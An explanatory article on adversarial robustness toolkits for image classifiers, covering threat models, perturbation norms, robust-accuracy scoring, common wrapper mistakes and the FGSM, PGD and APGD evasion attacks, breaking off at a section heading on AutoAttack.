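# Adversarial robustness toolkits: how attack libraries work and what their results show

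## What adversarial robustness toolkits are

An adversarial robustness toolkit is an open-source software library for attacking machine-learning models, so that the people who build or study a model can find out how it fails before somebody hostile does. It provides many attacks through one programming interface, and some toolkits also include defences and ways to measure how well a model withstands attacks. The best known are the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART), CleverHans and Foolbox, all written in Python. They grew out of research on image classifiers, programs that take a picture and return a label, and their effects are still easiest to see in pictures.

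### One altered photograph

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave a photograph of a panda to GoogLeNet, an image classifier trained on the ImageNet collection. GoogLeNet labelled it "panda" with 57.7% confidence. The researchers then computed whether raising or lowering each number in the image would increase the model's error, and moved each number by 0.007 in the direction that did. On GoogLeNet's input scale, 0.007 corresponds to the smallest step that an ordinary 8-bit image file can record. The altered image still looks like the same panda to a person, but GoogLeNet labelled it "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence.

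An adversarial example is an input altered on purpose so that a model gets it wrong. Some still work after the image is degraded. *Attacking machine learning with adversarial examples* (Goodfellow et al., OpenAI, 2017) shows an altered picture of a washer that a model still labelled "safe" after someone printed it on normal paper and photographed it with a phone.

Goodfellow and his co-authors explained that so small a change matters because its effects add up across many inputs. A linear model multiplies each input by a weight and sums the products. If there are n inputs, the weights have an average size of m, and the attacker moves every input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, the sum shifts by ε·m·n. In a hypothetical model with 100,000 inputs and an average weight size of 0.01, moving each input by 0.007 shifts the sum by 7. Deep networks are not linear, but the authors argued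 that they behave linearly enough for the same attack to work.

Random noise of the same size has far less effect, because its individual changes mostly cancel out. Training on random noise also does little to protect a network against adversarial examples. When Goodfellow and colleagues trained networks on handwritten digits with random noise added, the networks still misclassified 86.2% or 90.4% of adversarial digits, depending on the kind of noise, compared with 89.4% for a network trained without noise.

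Random testing can also miss rare failures. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, imagined a system that fails one time in a billion. A million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of catching it. Attack libraries are needed because an attack searches for the failure instead of relying on chance to find it.

### What the attacker wants, knows and may change

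"This model is robust" means little until somebody adds "against whom". The threat model supplies that: it states the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities.

An untargeted attack succeeds if the model outputs any wrong label, while a targeted attack succeeds only if the model outputs a label the attacker chose in advance. Sometimes only one kind of error helps the attacker. For example, a malware writer benefits when a detector passes the malware as harmless, but not when it flags a harmless program.

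The main division in attacker knowledge is between white-box and black-box access. A white-box attacker has the model's parameters and can compute its gradients, which measure how the model's error responds to a small change in each input value. A black-box attacker can only send inputs and read outputs, which may be full probabilities or just the winning label. Nicolae, Sinn and colleagues (2018) described two black-box approaches in *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0*. The attacker can train a surrogate model, attack it and use the resulting inputs on the target, or estimate the missing gradients numerically from the target's outputs. They also allowed for grey-box settings, where the attacker knows the architecture or the training data but not the parameters.

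Carlini and colleagues advised testers to assume that the attacker knows how the defence works. This is Kerckhoffs' principle from cryptography, which says that a system's security may depend on a secret key that can be replaced, but should not depend on a secret design. A defence that is robust against a fully informed attacker is also robust against a less informed one, but the reverse is not necessarily true.

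The attacker's capabilities are usually defined by a limit on how much the input can change. An altered input x′ counts only if its distance from the original x is at most ε, the perturbation budget. The way distance is measured has to be specified separately.

### Four ways to measure a change

Nearly all the attacks in these libraries measure the size of a change with one of four ℓp norms. Suppose an image has four pixel values, and an attacker adds 0.3 to the first, subtracts 0.4 from the second and leaves the other two alone. The change is the vector (0.3, −0.4, 0, 0). The table compares this change with one that adds 0.2 to every pixel.

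| Norm | What it measures | (0.3, −0.4, 0, 0) | (0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ0 | how many values changed | 2 | 4 |
| ℓ1 | sum of the absolute changes | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| ℓ2 | square root of the sum of squares (ordinary distance) | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| ℓ∞ | largest single change | 0.4 | 0.2 |

The concentrated change is smaller than the spread-out one under ℓ0 and ℓ1, but larger under ℓ2 and ℓ∞. A budget must therefore specify a norm as well as ε. With ε = 0.3, an ℓ∞ budget allows only the spread-out change, and an ℓ1 budget allows neither.

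The measured size of a change also depends on the pixel scale. One step of an 8-bit image is 1 on a scale from 0 to 255, about 0.004 on a scale from 0 to 1, and 0.007 on the scale that GoogLeNet used for the panda. Libraries have added their own conventions. In *Foolbox*, Rauber, Brendel and Bethge (2017) divided every value by the width of the allowed range and then reported averages instead of the usual ℓ1 and ℓ2 distances. On a scale from 0 to 1, the concentrated change above has a mean absolute distance of 0.175 and a mean squared distance of 0.0625.

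Norms only crudely approximate what real attackers do. A malware author does not care how many bytes differ as long as the program still runs and does its damage. Carlini and colleagues conceded that threat models built on ℓp norms are highly limited, but defended them on the grounds that a model that fails under small, well-defined changes will almost certainly fail under realistic ones. Withstanding the small changes does not prove that it would withstand realistic ones. Their defence seems fair, provided readers don't treat a good ℓ∞ score as proof of general robustness.

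The budget also limits which attacks count against a defence. If its designers claim resistance to ℓ2 changes of up to 1.5, an attack with an ℓ∞ change of less than 0.1 may be useful research, but it does not disprove that claim.

### The scores

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly under the attacks the tester ran, within the stated budget. Goodfellow and colleagues reported an early pair of these figures as error rates. Their networks misread about 1% of ordinary handwritten digits. Under a single-step attack with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.25, on pixels scaled from 0 to 1, the error rose to 89.4%, so robust accuracy was 10.6%. After adversarial training, in which the network learns from both adversarial and ordinary examples, the error under that attack fell to 17.9%.

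Robust accuracy measured under one attack is an upper bound on the true figure, which is accuracy against the worst permitted change to each input. For most models of interest, nobody can compute the true figure exactly. An attack searches for a change that causes an error and may miss one that exists, so another attack may find more errors and lower the measured accuracy.

Attack success rate depends on what the tester counts, so it doesn't always equal 100% minus robust accuracy. Suppose a model classifies 900 of 1,000 test images correctly, and an attack turns 600 of those 900 into errors. Clean accuracy is 90% and robust accuracy is 30%. The success rate is 67% of the images the model first got right, 60% of all images, or 70% of all images if the 100 it already got wrong also count as successes. Many researchers count a success only if the model classified the original input correctly,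 while others accept any change of label.

### Attacks beyond altered inputs

So far this section has covered only evasion, in which the attacker alters inputs to a trained model. IBM Research's announcement of ART 1.4, *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox*, lists three more threats.

- **Poisoning.** The attacker alters training data to change what the model learns. One result can be a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when an input carries a trigger of the attacker's choosing.
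- **Extraction.** The attacker sends queries to a model and trains a copy on the answers.
- **Inference.** The attacker uses a trained model to learn about its training data. Membership inference decides whether a given record was in that data, which is already a disclosure if every record came from patients with the same disease. Attribute inference fills in an unknown field of a known record, such as a salary. Model inversion reconstructs typical inputs of a class; IBM's demonstration recovered an image for each of the ten handwritten digits.

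The US standards institute, NIST (2025), groups attacks differently. It classifies extraction as a privacy attack, along with membership inference and data reconstruction. It also has a category for availability attacks, which disrupt other users' access to a system.

Toolkits cover the four threats very unequally. In *Sustainability of Open-Source Machine Learning Robustness Assessment Tools*, Owotogbe, Kumara and colleagues (2026) report that evasion attacks make up 89.1% of the attacks supported by the 28 open-source tools they surveyed.

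### Algorithms, libraries and benchmarks

Lists of "adversarial robustness tools" often mix three kinds of thing. DeepFool, published in 2015, is an attack algorithm that finds a small change that pushes an input across a model's decision boundary. Anyone can write code for it, and the developers of CleverHans, Foolbox and ART all did.

Those three are libraries, as are Torchattacks and AdvLib. Each is a software package that contains many algorithms, and the user decides which to run, on which model and with what settings. RobustBench is a benchmark rather than a library. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) fixed its tasks, the permitted changes and a standard set of attacks called AutoAttack, and ranked models on a public leaderboard.

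The libraries vary a good deal in scope. Owotogbe and colleagues counted attacks and defences from each project's documentation and related papers (AdvLib was not in their sample):

| Library | First code | Attacks | Defences |
|---|---|---|---|
| CleverHans | 2016 | 18 | 1 |
| Foolbox | 2017 | 55 | 0 |
| ART | 2017 | 74 | 37 |
| Torchattacks | 2019 | 34 | 0 |

### What each library was for

Ian Goodfellow and Nicolas Papernot led the collaboration that released CleverHans, the first of these toolkits, in 2016. Its developers meant it to help programmers build more robust models by generating adversarial examples during training, and to let researchers test their models against the same attack code as everyone else.

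The most important idea in *Technical Report on the cleverhans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (Papernot, Faghri and colleagues, 2016) is its case for shared attack code. Suppose one laboratory reports 80% accuracy under attack and another reports 50%, each using its own attack code. The first laboratory may have the more robust model, or its attack may be weaker because of a bug, too few steps or a badly chosen step size. The scores are not comparable because they cannot show which explanation is right. If both laboratories run the same implementation with the same settings, differences in attack code cannot explain the gap.

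Shared code gives everyone the same test but does not make that test hard, so high accuracy does not prove that a model is robust. A standard attack can fail against an unusual defence for reasons unrelated to robustness. Papernot and colleagues nevertheless wrote that CleverHans users could be assured that high accuracy meant a robust model. Carlini and colleagues later warned that running existing attacks with their default settings is not sufficient, because the attacks' inventors tuned them against older defences. Five of the nine people who wrote that warning, including Papernot and Goodfellow, had also co-written the CleverHans report.

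Rauber and colleagues, a group in Tübingen, followed with Foolbox in 2017. They complained that code for many attacks was unavailable or worked with only one deep-learning framework (the software for building and training neural networks), and that implementations of the same attack differed in many details. Foolbox offered interfaces to six frameworks and more than 15 attacks, and it let users choose what counts as a successful attack.

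In CleverHans, the one-step attack from the panda example was a fixed-budget attack, in which the user set ε and measured the model's accuracy. The Foolbox version was a minimum-norm attack, which searched for the smallest step that changed the label and reported its size as a distance. Since any one attack may fail to find the smallest change, Rauber and colleagues recommended running as many as possible on each input and keeping the smallest successful change.

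ART, which Nicolae and colleagues at IBM described in a 2018 paper, had a wider aim than attacks alone. The library included defences and detectors as well, so that users could combine and test them together. By version 1.0 it also handled decision trees, support vector machines and other models that are not neural networks. IBM had commercial as well as scientific reasons for this, because its business customers often keep their data in tables. Version 1.4 was the first to cover all four threats. IBM gave the project to the Linux Foundation's AI branch in June 2020, hoping that AI developers and security specialists outside the company would build it together.

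### Who uses them

Researchers who propose a defence are the most visible users of these toolkits, since they need attacks to test it and reviewers expect to see the results. Others attack a model only to improve it, by adding the adversarial examples to its training data. Engineers use the same code to test models before a release. In IBM's example, a company checks whether outsiders could use a model to work out whose records it was trained on, then checks again after adding a privacy defence.

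Security teams start from a likely attacker. Spam and malware are better examples than the altered stop signs that often appear in the literature on self-driving cars, because attackers profit when a filter fails. Carlini and colleagues noted that real adversaries may have little financial motive to attack a car. A team testing a spam filter against senders who cannot see the model needs black-box attacks and a limit on queries, while a team looking for the worst case for a car's vision system should give its simulated attacker full access to the model.

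## How a toolkit connects an attack to a model

A gradient-based attack needs three things from a model: its predictions, the range of values that an input may take, and the gradient of the loss (a number that measures how wrong a prediction is). The deep-learning frameworks PyTorch, TensorFlow and JAX supply these through different commands, so most toolkits put a wrapper around the model that lets the same attack run on models from any of these frameworks. A wrapper with the wrong settings often still runs and produces a plausible score, so these mistakes are hard to notice.

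### One run in ART

ART calls its wrapper an estimator. In this shortened example, a PyTorch model sorts 32 × 32 pixel colour images into ten classes, and the attack is the one-step method from the panda example.

```
model.eval()
classifier = PyTorchClassifier(
    model=model,                # returns logits
    loss=CrossEntropyLoss(),
    input_shape=(3, 32, 32),
    nb_classes=10,
    clip_values=(0.0, 1.0),
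    preprocessing=(mean, std))  # subtract, then divide
attack = FastGradientMethod(estimator=classifier, eps=8/255)
x_adv = attack.generate(x=x_test, y=y_test)
predicted = classifier.predict(x_adv).argmax(axis=1)
robust_accuracy = (predicted == y_test).mean()
```

The first line switches the model from training mode to evaluation mode. The estimator then stores the model and the information the attack needs about it. `clip_values` gives the lowest and highest permitted pixel values. `preprocessing` handles the normalisation that many image models need. The estimator subtracts a mean from each colour channel and divides by a standard deviation before the image reaches the model. Logits are the model's raw class scores, which the softmax function can turn into probabilities.

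When the user calls `generate`, the attack passes the images and their labels to the estimator's `loss_gradient` method. The estimator normalises the images, runs the model, computes the loss and works backwards to find how each pixel affects it. According to the ART release notes reprinted by Safety, the PyTorch and TensorFlow 2 estimators have, since version 1.5, been able to work backwards through the model and the normalisation in a single pass. The gradient is taken with respect to the original pixels, so ε is measured on their scale. The attack uses the gradient's signs to take a step of size ε, clips the result to the range from 0 to 1 and returns the altered images. The last two lines run those images through the same estimator and count how many it still labels correctly.

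Evasion attacks in the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART) share a common interface, so trying a different one often means changing only the line that creates the attack, but the estimator must supply what the new attack needs. The base class in *art.estimators* has little beyond training, prediction, loss values and a description of the input. One add-on class supplies loss gradients, which white-box attacks use, while others supply the activations of a neural network's hidden layers or the structure of a decision tree. Classifiers can also supply a separate gradient for each class, which helps an attack such as DeepFool compare the distances to several class boundaries.

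### Models that return only predictions

ART's `BlackBoxClassifier` is for black-box testing of models, such as one on another company's server. The user supplies the input shape, the number of classes and a prediction function, which can obtain predictions by any method. The wrapper provides no gradients, and ART cannot train the model behind it.

The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox documentation describes the prediction function's output as one-hot, meaning a row of zeros with a 1 at the predicted class. Some black-box attacks use changes in the class probabilities as they alter an image, but one-hot output stays the same until the predicted label changes. A tester who can see only labels therefore needs an attack designed to work without probabilities.

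The user can give this wrapper a table of stored inputs and their labels instead of a function. A table is enough for a membership-inference attack that uses only predictions the tester has already collected, but it does not work for an ordinary evasion attack because the altered images are not in the table. Even an unaltered input can fail to match if its decimal values have changed slightly in storage. ART can optionally match inputs approximately, but its developers warn that this is very slow.

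Other wrappers estimate the missing gradients from the model's predictions. ART has one, and so did version 2 of Foolbox. These wrappers let a user run gradient-based attacks on a black-box model, but each estimate requires extra queries and may be inaccurate.

### Four designs

The same one-step attack looks like this in four libraries, with the imports and the setting-up of the wrappers left out:

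```
# ART
FastGradientMethod(estimator=classifier, eps=8/255).generate(x=x, y=y)
# CleverHans 4
fast_gradient_method(model, x, 8/255, np.inf, clip_min=0, clip_max=1, y=y)
# Foolbox 3
LinfFastGradientAttack()(fmodel, x, y, epsilons=[8/255])
# Torchattacks
FGSM(model, eps=8/255)(x, y)
```

ART's design makes it easy to test very different models in the same way. The scikit-learn wrapper, for example, takes the same input limits and preprocessing settings as the PyTorch one. The design also requires a longer setup and more code for ART's developers to maintain. Estimators generally exchange data as NumPy arrays, the standard numerical format in Python, but some attacks also have versions for particular frameworks. The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox index lists separate NumPy, PyTorch and TensorFlow 2 versions of projected gradient descent, an attack that repeats the one-step method many times.

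Support also varies by framework. The JAX wrapper is still in ART's experimental module, and the user has to write its prediction, loss and update functions. The documentation describes a wrapper for MXNet, an older framework, but the release notes in NewReleases' *ART 1.20.0* list MXNet support as removed.

CleverHans has simplified how users run an attack. In version 2.1, which Papernot and colleagues described, the user created an attack object for TensorFlow and called its `generate` method. The call returned a plan for a calculation, and TensorFlow produced the altered images only when it ran that plan. In version 4, an attack is a function that takes the model and the inputs and returns altered inputs, which makes it easy to read, modify and place inside a training loop.

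CleverHans 4 has no wrapper to store the input range or the normalisation, so the user has to give the limits in every call and make normalisation part of the model. Each of the three frameworks has its own folder of attack code, according to the project description on Ecosyste.ms, and the developers were giving priority to PyTorch. An improvement to one framework's version of an attack therefore does not automatically carry over to the other two.

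Foolbox's developers avoided that duplication in version 3 by rebuilding the library on EagerPy, a layer that gives PyTorch, TensorFlow and JAX tensors (the arrays of numbers that these frameworks process) the same set of commands. The same attack code can then run directly on all three, without converting the data to NumPy first. The developers say in Ecosyste.ms' *Foolbox Native* that the new version is much faster than the first two. However, anyone writing a new Foolbox attack has to learn EagerPy's commands as well as those of their own framework.

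In Foolbox, the success criterion is a separate object. Besides untargeted and targeted errors, the original design by Rauber and colleagues could count an attack as successful if it pushed the correct label out of the model's top k guesses, lowered the original label's probability below a threshold, or raised a target label's probability above one. The top-k criterion is useful when a product shows its user five suggestions instead of one. Two Foolbox success rates can be based on different criteria, so a report has to state which one it used.

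A Foolbox attack accepts a list of ε values and returns three results for each: the raw altered inputs, the same inputs clipped to the budget, and a record of which ones succeeded. In Foolbox's example script, *single_attack_pytorch_resnet18.py*, the attack runs on 16 ImageNet pictures at 13 budgets from 0 to 1. The script subtracts the share of successes from 1 to get robust accuracy. As a check, it then classifies the clipped images again, because the raw ones might exceed ε.

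Torchattacks supports only PyTorch. The guide *adversarial-attacks-pytorch* shows the basic usage, in which the user creates an attack from the model and the attack's settings, then calls it on images and labels. PyTorch users need almost no setup, but a team that also wants to test a TensorFlow model or a decision tree needs a second library. The basic call has no setting for normalisation, so building that step into the model is safest.

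### Input range

Models trained on the same pictures can need different input formats. In older Foolbox example code, two ImageNet classifiers differ in this way: a Keras ResNet-50 takes pixel values from 0 to 255 with colour channels in blue, green, red order, while a PyTorch ResNet-18 takes values from 0 to 1. A user who feeds either model the wrong scale or channel order will usually see poor accuracy on clean images, and should correct the input before running any attack.

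A budget on the wrong scale is harder to spot, because clean accuracy stays normal. If the pixels run from 0 to 255 and the user sets ε to 8/255, the attack can change each pixel by only about 0.03 of a brightness level instead of the intended eight levels, so almost any model looks robust. The opposite mistake is to set ε to 8 when the pixels run from 0 to 1. The attack can then turn any pixel black or white, which makes almost any model look extremely vulnerable.

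ART's optional `clip_values` setting specifies the minimum and maximum input values. Without it, an attack may produce pixels darker than black or brighter than white, which no image file can store. Foolbox requires the user to state these limits when creating the wrapper. Its `transform_bounds` method lets a user treat a model that expects inputs from 0 to 255 as one that expects inputs from 0 to 1, and adjusts the preprocessing to match.

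### Normalisation outside the wrapper

Many PyTorch programs normalise images as they load them. A user may then pass these normalised images to an attack and leave the wrapper's own normalisation off, which is ART's default (it subtracts 0 and divides by 1). The model receives the input it expects, so clean accuracy is correct, but the attack wrongly measures ε in normalised units instead of the original pixel units.

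Normalisation turns a pixel value x into z = (x − μ)/σ, where μ is the channel's mean and σ its standard deviation. A change of Δz in the normalised value is therefore a change of σ·Δz in the pixel. Suppose σ is 0.247 and the user sets ε to 8/255, meaning eight brightness levels:

- The attack changes z by at most 8/255, or about 0.0314.
- The pixel changes by at most 0.247 × 0.0314, or about 0.0077.
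- On the 8-bit scale that is 0.0077 × 255, or about 2 brightness levels.

The user would report accuracy at 8/255 when the attack had a budget of only about 2/255. The model would look more robust than it is, and running the attack for longer would not correct the error. The correct ε in normalised units is 8/255 divided by 0.247, or about 0.127. Colour images usually have a different σ for each channel, so no single normalised ε gives every channel exactly the same pixel budget.

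Real figures show how much this can matter. In a PyTorch tutorial, Inkawhich (2018), in *Adversarial Example Generation*, attacked a classifier of handwritten digits with the one-step method. He applied ε correctly, on pixels from 0 to 1:

| ε in pixel units | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| 0 | 98.7% |
| 0.05 | 96.3% |
| 0.10 | 90.6% |
| 0.15 | 77.9% |
| 0.20 | 55.8% |
| 0.25 | 32.5% |
| 0.30 | 16.5% |

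The standard deviation in this tutorial is 0.3081. If Inkawhich had applied ε = 0.25 to the normalised digits, each original pixel would have changed by at most 0.077. Based on his results, the accuracy would have been between 90.6% and 96.3% instead of the correct 32.5%.

Inkawhich avoided this by undoing the normalisation before he applied ε. He then clipped the pixels to the range from 0 to 1 and normalised them again for the model. In normalised units, a black pixel in his data is about −0.42 and a white one about 2.82, so clipping those values to the same range would turn black into dark grey and white into a middling grey. That is a far larger change than ε allows, and it could make the model look weaker than it is.

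He computed the gradient on the normalised digits, which is harmless here because the one-step ℓ∞ attack uses only the gradient's sign, and dividing by a positive number does not change that sign. An ℓ2 attack on a colour image also uses the relative sizes of the gradient's components, so different standard deviations across the channels would make the attack's direction slightly wrong.

Running the attack with ε = 0 is a useful test of the setup, and ART has supported it for projected gradient descent since version 1.6. If accuracy changes even though the attack cannot alter the images, something is wrong with the pipeline. The test cannot reveal a unit error, because zero is the same in any units. Foolbox's example script measures the largest change to each image, which is a better check for unit errors. The change has to be measured in ordinary pixel values, because an attack that wrongly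 applied 8/255 to normalised values would still measure 8/255 on the normalised scale.

### Logits, probabilities and log-probabilities

PyTorch's `CrossEntropyLoss` expects logits and applies log-softmax itself. If the model's last layer has already turned its logits into probabilities, the loss applies softmax a second time. The predicted labels don't change, so the mistake doesn't show up in clean accuracy, but the gradient can shrink sharply.

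Suppose a targeted attack starts from an input to which a ten-class model assigns probability 0.999 for the current label and 0.001 for the target label. If the model returns logits, the derivative of the loss with respect to the target's logit is 0.001 − 1, or almost −1. If the model returns probabilities and the loss applies softmax again, the derivative is about −0.001. An attack that uses only the gradient's signs can still work until rounding turns the gradient into zeros, but one whose step length depends on the gradient's size may barely change the input.

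The Carlini–Wagner attack, which CleverHans and ART both include, has a different problem. Papernot and colleagues describe its confidence setting as the lead in logits that the wrong class must reach before the attack counts as a success. If the model returns probabilities instead of logits, that lead can never exceed 1, so a user who asks for a lead of 5 has set a criterion the attack cannot meet, however fragile the model is.

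ART's developers recommend logits where possible, and their Keras wrapper has a `use_logits` setting to specify which kind of output the model returns. Log-probabilities work correctly with `CrossEntropyLoss` because log-softmax leaves them unchanged. Inkawhich's model returns log-probabilities, and he used the matching negative log-likelihood loss, but `CrossEntropyLoss` would have given him the same result.

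### Training mode

Some layers behave differently in training and evaluation. During training, dropout switches off a random selection of a network's units on each pass. Inkawhich's digit model has dropout layers with rates of 25% and 50%. Batch normalisation rescales a layer's values, using the average and spread of the current batch of images in training mode and fixed figures from training in evaluation mode.

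If the user leaves the model in training mode, dropout randomly changes the network on each pass, so the attack computes its gradient on one version and the final test uses another. Batch normalisation can make the predicted label of one image depend on the other images in its batch. It also updates its stored averages on each pass, so the attack can alter the model while testing it. The resulting robustness score may be too high or too low, and it may change from run to run.

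Toolkits differ in how they make sure a model is in evaluation mode. Foolbox's example script calls `eval()` before it creates the wrapper. Perceptron Robustness Benchmark's code (*Source code for perceptron.models.classification.pytorch*) prints a warning if the model is still in training mode. ART 1.6 began switching modes automatically, using evaluation mode for predictions and gradients and training mode for fitting. Recurrent networks in PyTorch, which process sequences, can need training mode to compute gradients, so ART uses it for them but freezes their dropout and batch-normalisation layers.

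### Steps missing from the wrapper

A deployed system often does more than normalise an image, such as compressing it as a JPEG or rounding its values. Neither of these steps has a useful gradient, so a user may wrap only the neural network and attack that. The resulting score is valid for the network, but it can understate the full system's robustness, because compression might erase the attack's changes, or overstate it, because an attacker who knows about the compression might find changes that survive it.

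The final test should therefore include every step that the deployed system applies. ART lets the user add such steps to the estimator as preprocessing defences, and it supplies some, including JPEG compression. The attack still needs a gradient, so when a step isn't written for a particular framework, ART by default computes the gradient as if the step changed nothing. How good this approximation is depends on the step. The original Foolbox had a wrapper called `CompositeModel` that took predictions from one model and gradients from another, so a tester could check every altered image on the full system while taking gradients from the network alone.

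## Evasion attacks within a fixed perturbation budget

A model is either wrong or not, so a fixed-budget attack has no gradient of "wrongness" to follow. It tries to raise the loss instead, while keeping the change within ε:

```
maximise    L(f(x + δ), y)
subject to  ‖δ‖ ≤ ε   and   x + δ is a valid input
```

Here δ is the change, f(x + δ) is the model's output for the altered image, y is the correct label and L is the loss.

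The usual loss is cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives the correct label. It is an imperfect substitute for counting errors. Suppose an attack compares two perturbed versions of an image. On the first, a ten-class model gives the correct label a probability of 40% and spreads the rest evenly over the other nine, so it still classifies the image correctly, with a loss of 0.92. On the second, it gives the correct label 45% and one wrong label 55%, which is an error with a loss of only 0.80. An attack that maximizes cross-entropy would choose the first version.

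### A classifier small enough to solve by hand

A classifier with two inputs might compute f(x) = 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 5 and output one label when f is positive and the other when f is negative. At the point (3, 2), f = 9 + 8 − 5 = 12. The attacker wants to lower f to the boundary at 0 and may change each input by at most ε, which is an ℓ∞ budget.

Lowering x₁ by ε lowers f by 3ε, and lowering x₂ by ε lowers f by 4ε, so no permitted change can lower f by more than 7ε. The smallest budget that reaches the boundary is therefore 12/7, or about 1.71 per coordinate. Using all of it moves the input to (9/7, 2/7), where f is 0. With ε = 1, the lowest value of f within the budget is 5, at (2, 1), so every attack must fail, however long it runs.

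Limits on valid inputs can raise the budget an attacker needs. If neither input may fall below 0.5, x₂ can drop by only 1.5, and the smallest sufficient ε becomes 2.

Nobody can usually do this calculation for a deep network, so a failed attack leaves open whether ε was too small.

### One step: FGSM

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) is the one-step attack from the panda example. Its formula is:

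```
x′ = clip(x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(f(x), y)))
```

In the toy classifier, FGSM subtracts ε from both inputs, which is the worst permitted change. Goodfellow and colleagues pointed out that the method is exact for logistic regression, where the score is also a weighted sum of the inputs. Their logistic regression model for telling 3s from 7s misclassified 1.6% of ordinary digits and 99% of digits altered by FGSM with ε = 0.25.

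The CleverHans report by Papernot and colleagues omits the sign function from its formula for the fast gradient sign method. A programmer who followed the printed formula would change each pixel in proportion to its gradient, and the resulting change could be far smaller than ε.

A deep network's loss surface is curved, so the gradient at the original image may poorly predict the loss a distance ε away.

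### Many steps: PGD

Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes smaller steps and computes a new gradient after each one. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the standard attack, and they used it for adversarial training as well. The update is:

```
x_(t+1) = Π(x_t + α · sign(∇ₓ L(f(x_t), y)))
```

The step size is α, and Π is projection, which moves the result to the nearest permitted image. Under an ℓ∞ budget, projection clips each pixel to within ε of its original value and then to the valid range.

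The step size and the number of steps have to be chosen together. In the toy classifier with ε = 2, an adversarial example exists, but PGD fails to find it if it starts from (3, 2) and takes three steps of 0.5. Each input moves by only 1.5, and f is still 1.5. A fourth step brings f to −2, so the attack succeeds. On a curved loss surface, steps that are too large can make the attack jump back and forth over a peak without reaching it.

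PGD often starts at a random point within the budget because the gradient at the original image can be misleading. Random starts also make it worthwhile to repeat the attack. The tester then counts an image as broken if any run succeeds.

Mądry and colleagues measured the effect of these settings on an adversarially trained network for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, with ε = 0.3 and a step size of 0.01:

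| Attack | Steps | Runs per image | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 1 | 1 | 95.6% |
| PGD | 40 | 1 | 93.2% |
| PGD | 100 | 1 | 91.8% |
| PGD | 40 | 20 | 90.4% |
| PGD | 100 | 20 | 89.3% |

The attack in the last row computes 2,000 gradients per image. The gaps were larger on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. The network's accuracy was 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under PGD with seven steps and 45.8% under PGD with twenty.

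For a few images, the researchers started PGD from 100,000 random points. The runs ended far apart but with very similar losses. They conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better than PGD, so a network that resisted PGD would resist all such attacks. The conjecture has held up fairly well for their own networks under the ℓ∞ budgets they trained for, but not for many other models. In *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025), for example, a CIFAR-10 model had 51.31% accuracy under 50 steps of PGD but 42.43% under AutoAttack, a combination of four attacks.

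### A step size that adjusts itself

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, traced many of PGD's failures to its fixed step size and its loss. With a fixed step size, the loss usually stopped rising after a few steps, so running more steps did not guarantee a strong attack. Their replacement, Auto-PGD (APGD), starts with large steps to explore and shortens them when progress slows.

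The first step size is 2ε, enough to carry a pixel from one end of its permitted range to the other. In a run of 100 steps, APGD reviews its progress after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. It halves the step size if either of these is true:

- Fewer than 75% of the steps since the last review raised the loss.
- The step size did not change at the last review, and the best loss has not improved since then.

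After halving its step size, APGD returns to the best image it has found and searches around it. It also uses momentum, combining 75% of the new step with 25% of the previous move. The user chooses only the total number of steps.

Croce and Hein compared APGD with six versions of PGD on 43 models, giving each attack 100 steps and five restarts. With cross-entropy loss, APGD gave a lower robust accuracy than the best PGD version on 32 models, but the average gain was small. Robust accuracy averaged 54.00% under APGD and 54.84% under the PGD version that most often did best. Changing APGD's loss lowered the average to 48.53%, so the loss mattered much more than the step rule. Most of the models on which PGD did better had misleading gradients, and very large steps worked best on these, probably because they made PGD almost a random search.

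### Why cross-entropy can stall

Write z for the logits and p for the probabilities that softmax makes from them. The gradient of cross-entropy is

```
(p_y − 1) · ∇z_y  +  Σ p_i · ∇z_i      (sum over the wrong classes i)
```

If the model is almost certain of the correct label, p_y is close to 1 and every p_i is close to 0, so both parts of the gradient are nearly 0, and limited numerical precision can round them to exactly 0. For example, if the three largest logits are 5, 3 and 1, with the correct class first, p_y is about 0.87 (ignoring the other classes), which leaves a usable gradient. Multiplying all the logits by 100 doesn't change the model's decisions, but it reduces the probability of the nearest wrong class to about 10⁻⁸⁷, which is too small for a 32-bit number and is stored as 0. The gradient and its sign are then 0 at every pixel, so the attack leaves the image unchanged.

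APGD with cross-entropy only reduced the accuracy of a CIFAR-10 model by Atzmon and colleagues to 79.67%, from a clean accuracy of 81.30%. Dividing the model's logits by a constant made cross-entropy attacks much more effective.

Croce and Hein's own remedy was the difference-of-logits-ratio (DLR) loss:

```
DLR = −(z_y − largest wrong logit) / (largest logit − third-largest logit)
```

For the logits 5, 3 and 1, DLR is −(5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = −0.5. For 500, 300 and 100 it is still −0.5, because the factor of 100 cancels, as it does in the gradient. DLR is positive only when the model is wrong, so raising it is closer to the attacker's aim than raising cross-entropy. A targeted version of APGD with this loss reduced the Atzmon model's accuracy under attack to 41.16%.

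DLR needs at least three classes and doesn't use any logits outside the few in its formula. In *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*, Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025) kept cross-entropy but rescaled the logits. Their attack divides all the logits by the gap between the two largest, then multiplies them by a factor chosen to keep rounding errors small. They report better results than with plain cross-entropy or DLR on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

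Stalled gradients still affect published tests. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025), a study of models for voting, reports an attack based on cross-entropy that left a network 16% accurate with ε = 255/255. That budget lets an attacker replace the whole image, so accuracy should have been 0%. Running an attack once with an unlimited budget takes little compute and can show that it has stalled.

### The four parts of AutoAttack

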